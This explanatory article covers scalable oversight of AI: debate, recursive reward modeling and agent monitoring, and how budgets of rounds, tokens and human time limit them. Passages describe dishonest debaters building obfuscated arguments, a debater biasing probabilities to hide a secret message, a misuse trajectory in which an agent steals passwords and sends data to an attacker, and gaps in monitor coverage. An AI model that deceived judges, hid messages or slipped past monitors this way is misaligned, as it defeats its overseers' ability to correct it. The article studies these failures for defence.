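# How inference budgets constrain the reliability of scalable oversight protocols

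## What oversight protocols are and what they spend

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker supervisor judge work it could not do, or fully check, alone. The supervisor may be a person or a small AI model. The work comes from a stronger model, which may have written a program, answered a physics question or operated a computer for several hours. Helping the supervisor uses resources: the text that models read and write, queries to trusted sources, and people's time. The oversight budget is the limit a developer sets on these resources for one piece of AI work.

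Developers need such methods because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of work that people judge badly without help, such as machine code, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that human labels are also expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so the ratings lag behind the model in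 training.

All the protocols rely on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but a proposed trip can be checked quickly. Leike and colleagues assume this gap exists for most tasks, but they concede exceptions. A bare yes or no is about as hard to check as to produce, though checking is usually easier if an explanation is attached.

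### Debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a game in which two models argue before a judge, who is either a human or a weaker model. Both debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

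Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. Since each statement can flip the verdict, the debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels able to decide.

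Experiments mostly replace that rule with a fixed number of rounds. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used three by default, as did *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The second paper's reason is that three is the fewest rounds that allow a reasonable exchange, in which a debater can attack the opponent's case in round two and defend its own in round three. Either way, the judge hears a single line of argument, not the full list of points for and against Bali. If both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about the lines they left out.

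Two protocols related to debate recur in the literature. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison, although *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same situation. Elasky and colleagues use a critic instead of a second advocate. One model proposes a solution, the critic looks for faults in it but may agree, and the judge rules on the proposal.

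### Recursive reward modeling

A reward model learns from a user's feedback to score another model's behaviour, so the user does not have to score every attempt. Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, adds models that help the user give this feedback. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for each training signal would be too slow, so the developer first trains an assistant on easier tasks, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. The agent then writes a novel, the user rates it with the help of the assistant's reports, and the reward model learns from that rating. Training then adjusts the agent to score well with the reward model.

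In their notation, agent *A*ₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent *A*ₖ, which then becomes the helper for the next agent. The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. As *k* grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on the earlier agents. Together, the helpers also have to cover every part of the evaluation. If none of them checks, say, whether a novel's ending makes sense, training may change the ending in arbitrary ways. When helpers consult helpers of their own, the number of model calls grows with depth.

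### Monitoring an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's actions, tool results and reasoning. A monitor is a model or detector that reads another model's actions, reasoning or internal activity and flags what looks wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI monitors in training, testing and deployment. Longer runs are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which led the company to add monitoring of whole trajectories.

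Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by which part of the trajectory it sees, at which messages it gives a score, and how it computes that score. Their monitors give suspicion scores from 1 to 10, averaged over several samples, and raise a flag the first time a score reaches a chosen threshold. In one of their trajectories, a user splits a theft into harmless-looking requests. The agent drafts a fake email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues give credit only for a first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the theft, so a flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

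### What a budget limits

A budget can limit four things: rounds, tokens, verifier calls and human minutes.

Rounds are easiest to see in debate, where each side gives one speech per round. Recursive reward modeling uses rounds to add levels of helpers and to grade the same work repeatedly. In monitoring, the nearest equivalent is how often the monitor scores, which may be every message, every tenth message, or only the finished trajectory.

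Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write, and the units by which developers charge for using them. Debaters use tokens to make speeches and reread the transcript, and helpers in recursive reward modeling use them to write reports. Monitors use the great majority of theirs to read. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a test of monitors on long agent runs, reading took about 90% of the monitor's tokens and writing the rest. The monitor used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, so a run of fifty steps would use 180,000 to 235,000, plus a few thousand for setup. A monitor that rereads from the beginning at each of 68 messages reads 2,346 messages in all. Reading only the newest message each time reduces the total to 68, but the monitor may well miss a theft that no single message reveals.

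A verifier call is one query to a trusted source that settles one narrow question. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges and debaters a tool that confirms whether a quoted passage occurs in the source article. Theorists often treat the human as the trusted source. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as an oracle that answers single questions, and the aim is to solve hard problems with few queries to it. In recursive reward modeling, a call might confirm that an experiment produced the numbers in a paper, and in monitoring it might be a test of one suspicious piece of code.

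Human time is often the scarcest resource. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes it as typically one of the most expensive resources and measures a debate by how much of it the judge has to inspect. Irving and colleagues proposed saving judges' time by training a model to predict their verdicts, so that people judge only a minority of debates. Recursive reward modeling needs people at every level, if only to rate the helpers' work. In monitoring, people review the cases that a machine has already flagged. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers.

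### Money, delay and the moment of the check

A check that costs little money can still cause a long delay. Anthropic has offered a 50% discount on large batches of requests to customers who accept delayed answers. A team can use such a discount to audit finished trajectories overnight, but not to approve an agent's next action, because the agent stands idle until the answer comes. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time may cost little in wages, but an agent that needs twenty such approvals loses more than three hours. Delay is also why much monitoring happens after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster system could eventually let OpenAI check actions before the agent takes them.

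*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two purposes of oversight that are often conflated. Oversight can be a training method that makes honesty the model's best strategy, or a mechanism that catches false statements and bad actions when the model is in use. These purposes call for different budgets. Debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it is a training method, so the developer uses compute on debates during training, and afterward the model can answer users' questions without one. Monitoring requires compute for as long as the model is in use, because each new run has to be checked.

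Some errors also do more damage than others. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge that endorses a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while one that rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. Once the model is in use, missing one harmful action can cause the whole loss, since leaked data cannot be recalled. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident.

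### The price of a longer debate

When each speaker in a debate first rereads everything said so far, writing grows in proportion to the length of the debate and rereading grows roughly with its square. For example, if two speakers alternate and each speech runs to 500 tokens, three rounds make six speeches, or 3,000 tokens written. The first speech requires no rereading, the second requires 500 tokens, the third 1,000, and so on up to 2,500 for the sixth, for a total of 7,500. Six rounds double the writing to 6,000 tokens but raise the rereading to 33,000. In general, *n* speeches of length *L* require *nL* tokens of writing and *Ln*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of rereading.

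These figures are low because they leave out the question, the instructions and the judge's reading of the transcript, which adds 3,000 or 6,000 tokens. They also assume one draft per speech. In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues had the model write four versions of each speech and pick the most persuasive. That would turn 3,000 written tokens into 12,000, not counting the debaters' private reasoning, which the judge never saw.

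Caching makes the rereading cheaper. A model computes intermediate states as it reads text. A cache stores those states so that a later request with an identical beginning can reuse them, as OpenAI's guide to the technique explains. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read, $20 per million written, $5 per million read and stored in the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 per million reread from it. At these rates, the three-round debate costs 9 cents without a cache and the six-round debate costs 25 cents, or 2.8 times as much. If every speech enters a shared cache once and later speakers reread it from there, the totals fall to about 7 and 15 cents. Doubling the rounds then roughly doubles the price, most of which is for the tokens the models write.

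How much caching saves depends on the protocol's design. The beginning of each request must match exactly, so two debaters who start from different instructions cannot share a cache, and the six-round debate then costs nearly 18 cents. A judge that runs on a different model cannot reuse the debaters' stored states. Text must also reach a minimum length before it can be cached, which is 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so the first speech alone would be slightly too short. If a human judge takes ten minutes to ask a question between rounds, a five-minute cache will expire before the debate resumes.

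Caching also reduces delay, mostly for long texts. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that with a cache, the first word of a reply came 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts above 150,000. Caching therefore helps a monitor that rereads a long trajectory much more than it helps a short debate. It does not lower the cost of human time or verifier calls.

### Measuring what the spending buys

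Two rates describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. As an invented example, suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 20 are sabotage and 980 are harmless. A developer tries a monitor at three levels of spending, each time setting the threshold so that the monitor flags 49 harmless runs.

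| Tokens per run | Bad runs flagged (of 20) | Harmless runs flagged (of 980) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 49 | 50% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% |
| 200,000 | 17 | 49 | 85% | 5% |

A cost-accuracy curve plots a protocol's accuracy against what it spends. Here the monitor finds six more bad runs with the first tenfold increase in spending and one more with the next, so the curve flattens. For monitors, the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is a better vertical axis than accuracy, because a monitor that never flags anything would be right in 98% of these runs. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors this way, allowing false alarms on fewer than 10% of harmless trajectories, because misuse is rare in real traffic and a developer can review only so many flagged runs. Even at a 5% false alarm rate, about three quarters of the flagged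 runs in the middle row are harmless, and at ten minutes each the 65 reviews take almost eleven hours.

Actual curves can flatten later. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent improved as it used more computation, and improved faster when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

Judge accuracy, the usual measure for debate, also has a weakness, because it can be high even when a protocol provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model chooses to say. The model they tried already chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this protocol would score very well while using almost no compute. They prefer to measure how much better a model does with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

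The detection rate is also hard to know outside the laboratory, because nobody has a full list of the bad cases. When AISI built a monitor for cheating in its own tests, it estimated the misses by running the monitor on cheating that staff had already found by hand, and treated the counts as a lower bound. Incomplete coverage lowers the real detection rate further, where coverage is the share of a developer's model activity that any monitor checks. A monitor that detects 80% of the bad runs it checks, but checks only 60% of all runs, catches 48% of the bad ones if they are spread evenly.

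### Four views on small budgets

Some theorists hold that a few well-placed checks suffice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in an idealised debate the amount a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Many who build monitors think a developer can watch all activity within budget by using a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to detectors that need more. Sceptics answer that tight budgets hide failures, because the cases a short check misses are also missing from the statistics used to judge it. Others think the main limit is the quality of the signal or the coverage, not the size of the budget. In support of this view, Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, and that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at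 spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

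## The case that a judge needs only a few checks

The strongest case for small budgets comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Its theorems describe idealised debates in which a judge can determine the result of an enormous computation by checking one small part of it. They also show how much work the debaters must do for this to work.

### How a short debate settles a long question

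Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that decides whether a statement is true in a time that grows polynomially with the length *n* of the question, as *n*² or *n*³ does. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve within that time. If a model proposes an answer with evidence, the judge can also handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Complexity theorists believe that an opponent's objection extends the range further, and that a reply to the objection extends it again. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

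One of their examples is counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She has to say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If she gives the true figure, 43,390, she must claim 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice splits it again. After twenty halvings, her extra prime has to be one particular number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Until then, the judge has only added and subtracted. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

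Sometimes a judge needs only the possibility of a check. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each player can reveal only one pixel to prove a claim. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it is not, he can reveal it and win. If Bob reveals nothing, the judge can take Alice's word. Irving and colleagues ran no formal experiment, but players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

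Bob's part in the prime example is much harder than the judge's. To choose the right half, he has to count the primes in it, which the judge does not have to do. The theorem accounts for this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Cross-examination

Halving takes one round per split, but cross-examination takes only a single challenge. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer. Bob then looks for a step that does not follow from the steps before it, and names its position. The judge reads that step and the few earlier steps it depends on. Bob wins if the step is wrong; otherwise Alice wins.

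Suppose Alice goes through a list of a thousand payments and writes a running total after each one. At line 412 she adds 45 to 9,275 and writes 9,310. Bob points to line 412. The judge reads the three numbers, sees that the total should be 9,320, and rules against Alice without checking the other 999 lines. Alice could change line 411 so that line 412 adds up, but then line 411 would no longer follow from line 410. If her final total is wrong, there must be an error in at least one line, and Bob only has to point out one.

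*Writeup*, a 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, brought cross-examination into AI debate. In their debates between people, it solved a problem that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. Dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, a developer can save a copy of the model when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot fit its answer to the dispute. The opponent can also ask a copy about any single step of a computation, which makes it possible to debate computations too long to write down.

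### Debate query complexity

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's effort by the number of bits the judge reads, which lets them prove theorems about it. They consider a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits. The two debaters know the input and write a transcript, whose length does not count toward the judge's effort. The judge may read any bits of the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on those already read. The question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits the judge can read in a protocol where the honest debater always wins, whatever the opponent does.

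The main upper bound comes from cross-examination. Any computation on inputs of a fixed length can be written as a circuit of gates that each take two bits and output one. Alice writes the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not match its inputs. The judge reads log₂(size) bits to identify the gate Bob named, where size is the number of gates, and three more bits to get Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. The debate query complexity is therefore at most log₂(size) + 3. Another protocol does better for shallow circuits. The debaters trace a path from the output back to one input, and the judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth.

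The lower bound rests on a counting argument. A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log *n*. A judge who chooses positions at random and may err a third of the time must still read at least log *n* − 3 bits.

A large class of problems lies between these bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not on its content. To show that the judge needs to read only that many bits for every such problem, they start from Irving and colleagues' kind of debate, with a polynomial-time judge. Alice then also writes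 out the judge's computation, and Bob points to one faulty gate in it. For the converse, they note that a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many positions, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do.

For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 bits, one for each gate. The judge reads 23 bits, 20 to learn which gate Bob has named and 3 to check it. The table continues the calculation and adds what Alice's part would cost if a model wrote one token per gate, at Anthropic's listed price of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5.

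| Gates | Bits the judge reads | Bits Alice writes | Cost of Alice's writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 13 | 1,024 | 2 cents |
| 2²⁰ | 23 | 1,048,576 | $21 |
| 2³⁰ | 33 | 1.07 billion | about $21,000 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 43 | 1.1 trillion | about $22 million |

The dollar figures apply only where each step requires running a model, since a computer evaluates ordinary circuits for almost nothing. They still show that the cost has shifted from the judge to the debaters. Each time the computation doubles, the judge has to read only one more bit, but the work of both debaters doubles because Bob has to check the gates that Alice writes.

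Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure matches their lower bound. Their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and is 63 bits for a circuit with *n*³ gates. The judge would still read very little, but Alice would have to write about 10¹⁸ bits to make that possible.

It would be hard to prove that any practical problem requires the judge to read many more bits than the minimum. A proof that a problem in NP requires log *n* + 6 bits would also show that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates, but the best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*.

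Bits are a poor measure of human effort, however. Of the 23 bits, 20 give the address of a gate and only 3 are evidence. The theorem also assumes that the judge knows what kind of gate it is and what feeds into it. In a legal analysis, the equivalent of checking a gate might be deciding whether one clause conflicts with another, which has a yes-or-no answer but could take a lawyer an hour.

### Limiting the debaters' work

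A developer cannot build an honest debater that needs unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) try to remove that requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater must also be able to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

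The formal setup represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Instructions in ordinary language replace the circuit, and some steps consult the oracle. The motivating case is a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example. With cross-examination, one model sets out the reasoning for the entire contract and the other points to one step. For a computation of *T* steps, each honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The number of questions that go to human raters stays constant regardless of the contract's length.

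Competition between the debaters has a technical purpose. Classical theorems show that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of very complex facts, but those theorems fail in general when the computation consults a black box, or oracle. Adding a rival who points out errors restores the guarantee. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for such computations.

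Unlike the original proposal, the doubly-efficient version also uses compute after training, because it still runs the debate when the model is in use. No human raters take part at that stage, and the developer accepts the first model's answer unless the second model reports a flaw.

### When the judge is partly random

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extended the 2023 protocol to an oracle that says yes with some probability. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out those with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice states how likely a human rater is to see such a flaw, say 75%. A random draw with that probability then decides whether the review counts the study as flawed. Alice and Bob each supply a random number for the draw, so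 neither can control the result alone. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then asks raters the same question many times, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

Small errors can add up over a long computation, so the theorem assumes that the whole procedure is *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if no single judgment shifts by more than one percentage point, the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. *K* is large when checking a contract that is sound only if all 100 of its clauses are sound. If the chance that a rater approves each clause drops from 100% to 99%, the chance that all 100 pass drops to 37%, so *K* is at least 63.

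The number of questions to human raters grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. With the published figures and *K* = 1, the judge has to draw about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. The published bound is deliberately cautious, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. But the protocol still requires an estimate accurate to a sixth of a percentage point, which by ordinary polling arithmetic takes hundreds of thousands of answers. Even then, the debate is only guaranteed to accept a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes it more reliable but multiplies the number of answers needed.

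These results support small judge budgets for questions with clear answers. For contested questions, they support a budget that is large but stays fixed as the work grows, which is valuable for very long tasks.

### Obfuscated arguments

A second limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that the debater has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Debate was attractive because two debaters could go straight to the disputed point and leave the rest of the argument unwritten, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit the unwritten parts.

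In one set of experiments, people debated physics questions, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters learned to build long arguments in which each step looked plausible and at least one was false, though nobody could tell which. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, either the claim they are defending happens to be true, or they have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

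For example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime, meaning it has no factors besides 1 and itself. Bob knows she is wrong because he has run a standard test that can show factors exist without finding them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range is empty. Bob has to choose a range that contains a factor, which amounts to factoring the number, and much modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. Both debaters know that Alice's argument contains an error, but neither can point to it.

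Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge who discounts any argument with too many steps to check may also discount honest ones. An honest expert may need a long chain of steps, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains a mistake without saying where. Checking a few steps may not help the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too.

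A small budget is least useful against a long argument with a single false step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random finds it 2% of the time, and needs to check 950 to find it 95% of the time. A judge with the budget for that does not need a debate, since both sides could write out their arguments for a model to check in full. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checking would find the flaw, either because the argument has few steps or because it stays valid unless many of its steps are wrong.

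### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, which she breaks down in turn. In every round but the last, the scoring compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his figures for its parts. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the scoring compares Bob's earlier probability with a human judgment instead.

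Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits each part into ten more, he will probably be off by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing because she can't predict Bob's errors any better than he can.

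An honest Alice can still win. If Bob gives low probabilities to true claims, she follows the one he underrates the most. He then either keeps underrating it until the human answers in the last round, or corrects himself before then and contradicts his earlier probability. Because the stakes rise with each round, her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

Her victory depends on a stability assumption. A way of breaking down a claim is ρ-stable if the whole has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each part has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail before the majority changed, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A proof with *q* steps, all of them necessary, has ρ = *q*. With ten steps, a 1% risk of error in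 each can become a 10% risk overall, so the protocol helps little with long proofs.

Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but he may also defeat Alice's true ones. Rejecting a true argument is less harmful in a training method than accepting a false one, but it means that a model may find the answer to an important question and be unable to produce an argument for it that would withstand Bob's challenges.

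The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one part is true given that others are. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each part by itself. It guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's computation grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. For ten parts, that is a factor of more than a billion.

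Barnes also doubts that the protocol settles the original problem. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an online summary, she praised the formal work but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from the physics debates. The difficulty in those debates was recognising honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the protocol rejects these along with the dishonest ones. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. Neither side has data on how often true claims have stable arguments.

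*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes some of the other weaknesses. Alice again breaks down her claim and says which parts are true. Bob may object that her conclusion depends too much on single parts, in which case she loses, or he may pick a part at random for further debate. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her and in truth no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support are miscounted, so one random pick from them has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. If she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, Bob objects, since a single error would reverse the majority. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

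In a debate with *d* levels, a single run of the method is guaranteed only a 1/ρ^*d* chance of catching a lie, so the developer needs on the order of ρ^*d* runs. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 64 runs, compared with 970,299 claims to check if Alice makes 99 at each step. With ten levels, it is more than a million runs. The paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better as long as human judgment remains a black box. Either people must answer that many questions or a debater must predict the answers. The earlier theorem's figure of 23 bits is possible only because Bob has already done his search before the debate.

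### Honest debaters with other aims

A debater can argue for the correct verdict and still choose evidence that serves another aim. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can win truthfully while choosing, from all the sound evidence, the items that hint at neglect.

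Holland and colleagues analyse the 2023 protocol for a partly random judge, in which Alice states a probability at each step. Alice has a secret with two possible values. She raises all her probabilities by a small amount Δ for one value and lowers them by Δ for the other. They prove that if Δ is small enough, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the unbiased computation would give. Bob has no grounds for a challenge, because each probability is within the margin that the protocol allows for honest estimation error.

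The transcript meanwhile reveals the secret to anyone who knows what to look for. The information it carries about the secret grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the secret is fully revealed. In the protocol's most lenient case, the theorem covers biases of up to about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after 5.8 million steps, though the theorem leaves the constant of proportionality open. A long written computation saves the judge effort but also gives a debater more room to hide a message. The result applies only to steps with real uncertainty, because a step of pure logic has one right value, which leaves no room for a small bias.

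This result concerns incentives, not any trained model. The protocol neither rewards nor punishes bias within the permitted margin, so even a slight preference for some other outcome can decide what the debater does. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge a drift, meaning a run of errors in the same direction over the last *W* steps. An honest debater then still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias is at least 1/√*W* of the protocol's basic tolerance wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to audit the whole window. A window of 256 steps only just reaches the range of biases that the original protocol cannot detect, and catching biases a tenth of that size takes 25,600 steps.

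### What the theorems assume

Experiments with model judges test whether debate produces a trustworthy reward, but Elasky and colleagues note that the safety argument for debate needs further assumptions about training and obfuscation. The theorems rest on several conditions that real judges and real debaters may break:

- The judge gets the single disputed step right. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe. Asking more raters averages out random errors but not a bias they all share. Irving's own example is the optimism people feel about new safety schemes.
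- The judge can understand a step without its surroundings. In a proof thousands of pages long, the dispute might come down to whether a lemma on page 1729 follows from an earlier theorem, with every term in it unfamiliar to the judge.
- The facts that debaters reveal are genuine. No debate can settle how a coin landed if nobody can show the coin.
- The debate fits the budget. When a question needs more turns than the limit allows, the honest move is to argue that it cannot be settled in time, and the judge has to reward that. A developer may not notice if debaters claim to know the answer in such cases.
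- The argument exists in a form that people can follow. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often entitled to be 90% sure of something they could not prove step by step to a layperson.
- Bob knows what Alice knows. Irving expects this to hold for two copies of one model, especially if Bob can see Alice's reasoning, and to fail if Alice is the stronger model.
- The debaters can predict human answers accurately. The 2023 protocol gives them the same oracle as the judge, and its designers list weaker versions as an open problem.
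- The pieces of evidence behind a stable argument are independent. Ten studies that share one faulty dataset count as one, and the judge may have no way of knowing that they share it.
- Training finds the honest strategy and stays there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again.

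## The case for cheap screening with costly follow-up

A developer monitoring a model in use has no debate opponent to point out which step to check, and must find a few harmful cases among millions of harmless ones. Many engineers solve this with a cascade, in which a light check screens all activity and a strong model reads only what the check flags. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents, for example, raised fewer than one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 trajectories. A strong model that read every trajectory would use nearly all of its compute confirming that nothing was wrong.

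### The arithmetic

Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the first detector on one case, *c*₂ the cost of having the strong model read it, and *a* the share of cases the detector escalates. Only escalated cases incur *c*₂, so the average cost per case is *c*₁ + *a*·*c*₂. The cascade catches a bad case only if both stages flag it, so its detection rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the second stage's rate on the bad cases escalated to it. This rate can never exceed the first stage's.

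Suppose the detector costs 0.001 per case, the strong model costs 1, and the detector escalates 2% of cases. The average cost per case is 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.021, about 1/48 of the cost of sending every case to the strong model. If the detector catches 90% of bad cases and the strong model catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. A strong model that read every case and caught 95% of the bad ones would catch 9.5 more per hundred than the cascade.

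The loss may be smaller, because the two stages may fail on the same cases. If the detector misses every bad case that the strong model would miss, the cascade catches 90% of bad cases. If the two stages never miss the same case, it catches 85%.

Almost all the money in this example goes on escalated cases (0.020 of the 0.021), so making the detector cheaper would save very little. The total depends mainly on the escalation rate *a*, which is almost the same as the detector's false alarm rate when bad cases are rare. A detector that flags 20% of harmless cases instead of 2% raises the cost nearly tenfold.

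### Activation probes

Of the detectors in use, activation probes need the least compute. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers carry information about what the text means, and a probe is a small classifier that uses this information. To build one, a developer runs the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations, and fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful text and low for harmless text. The probe then computes this sum for each token of new text, combines the results into a score, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold.

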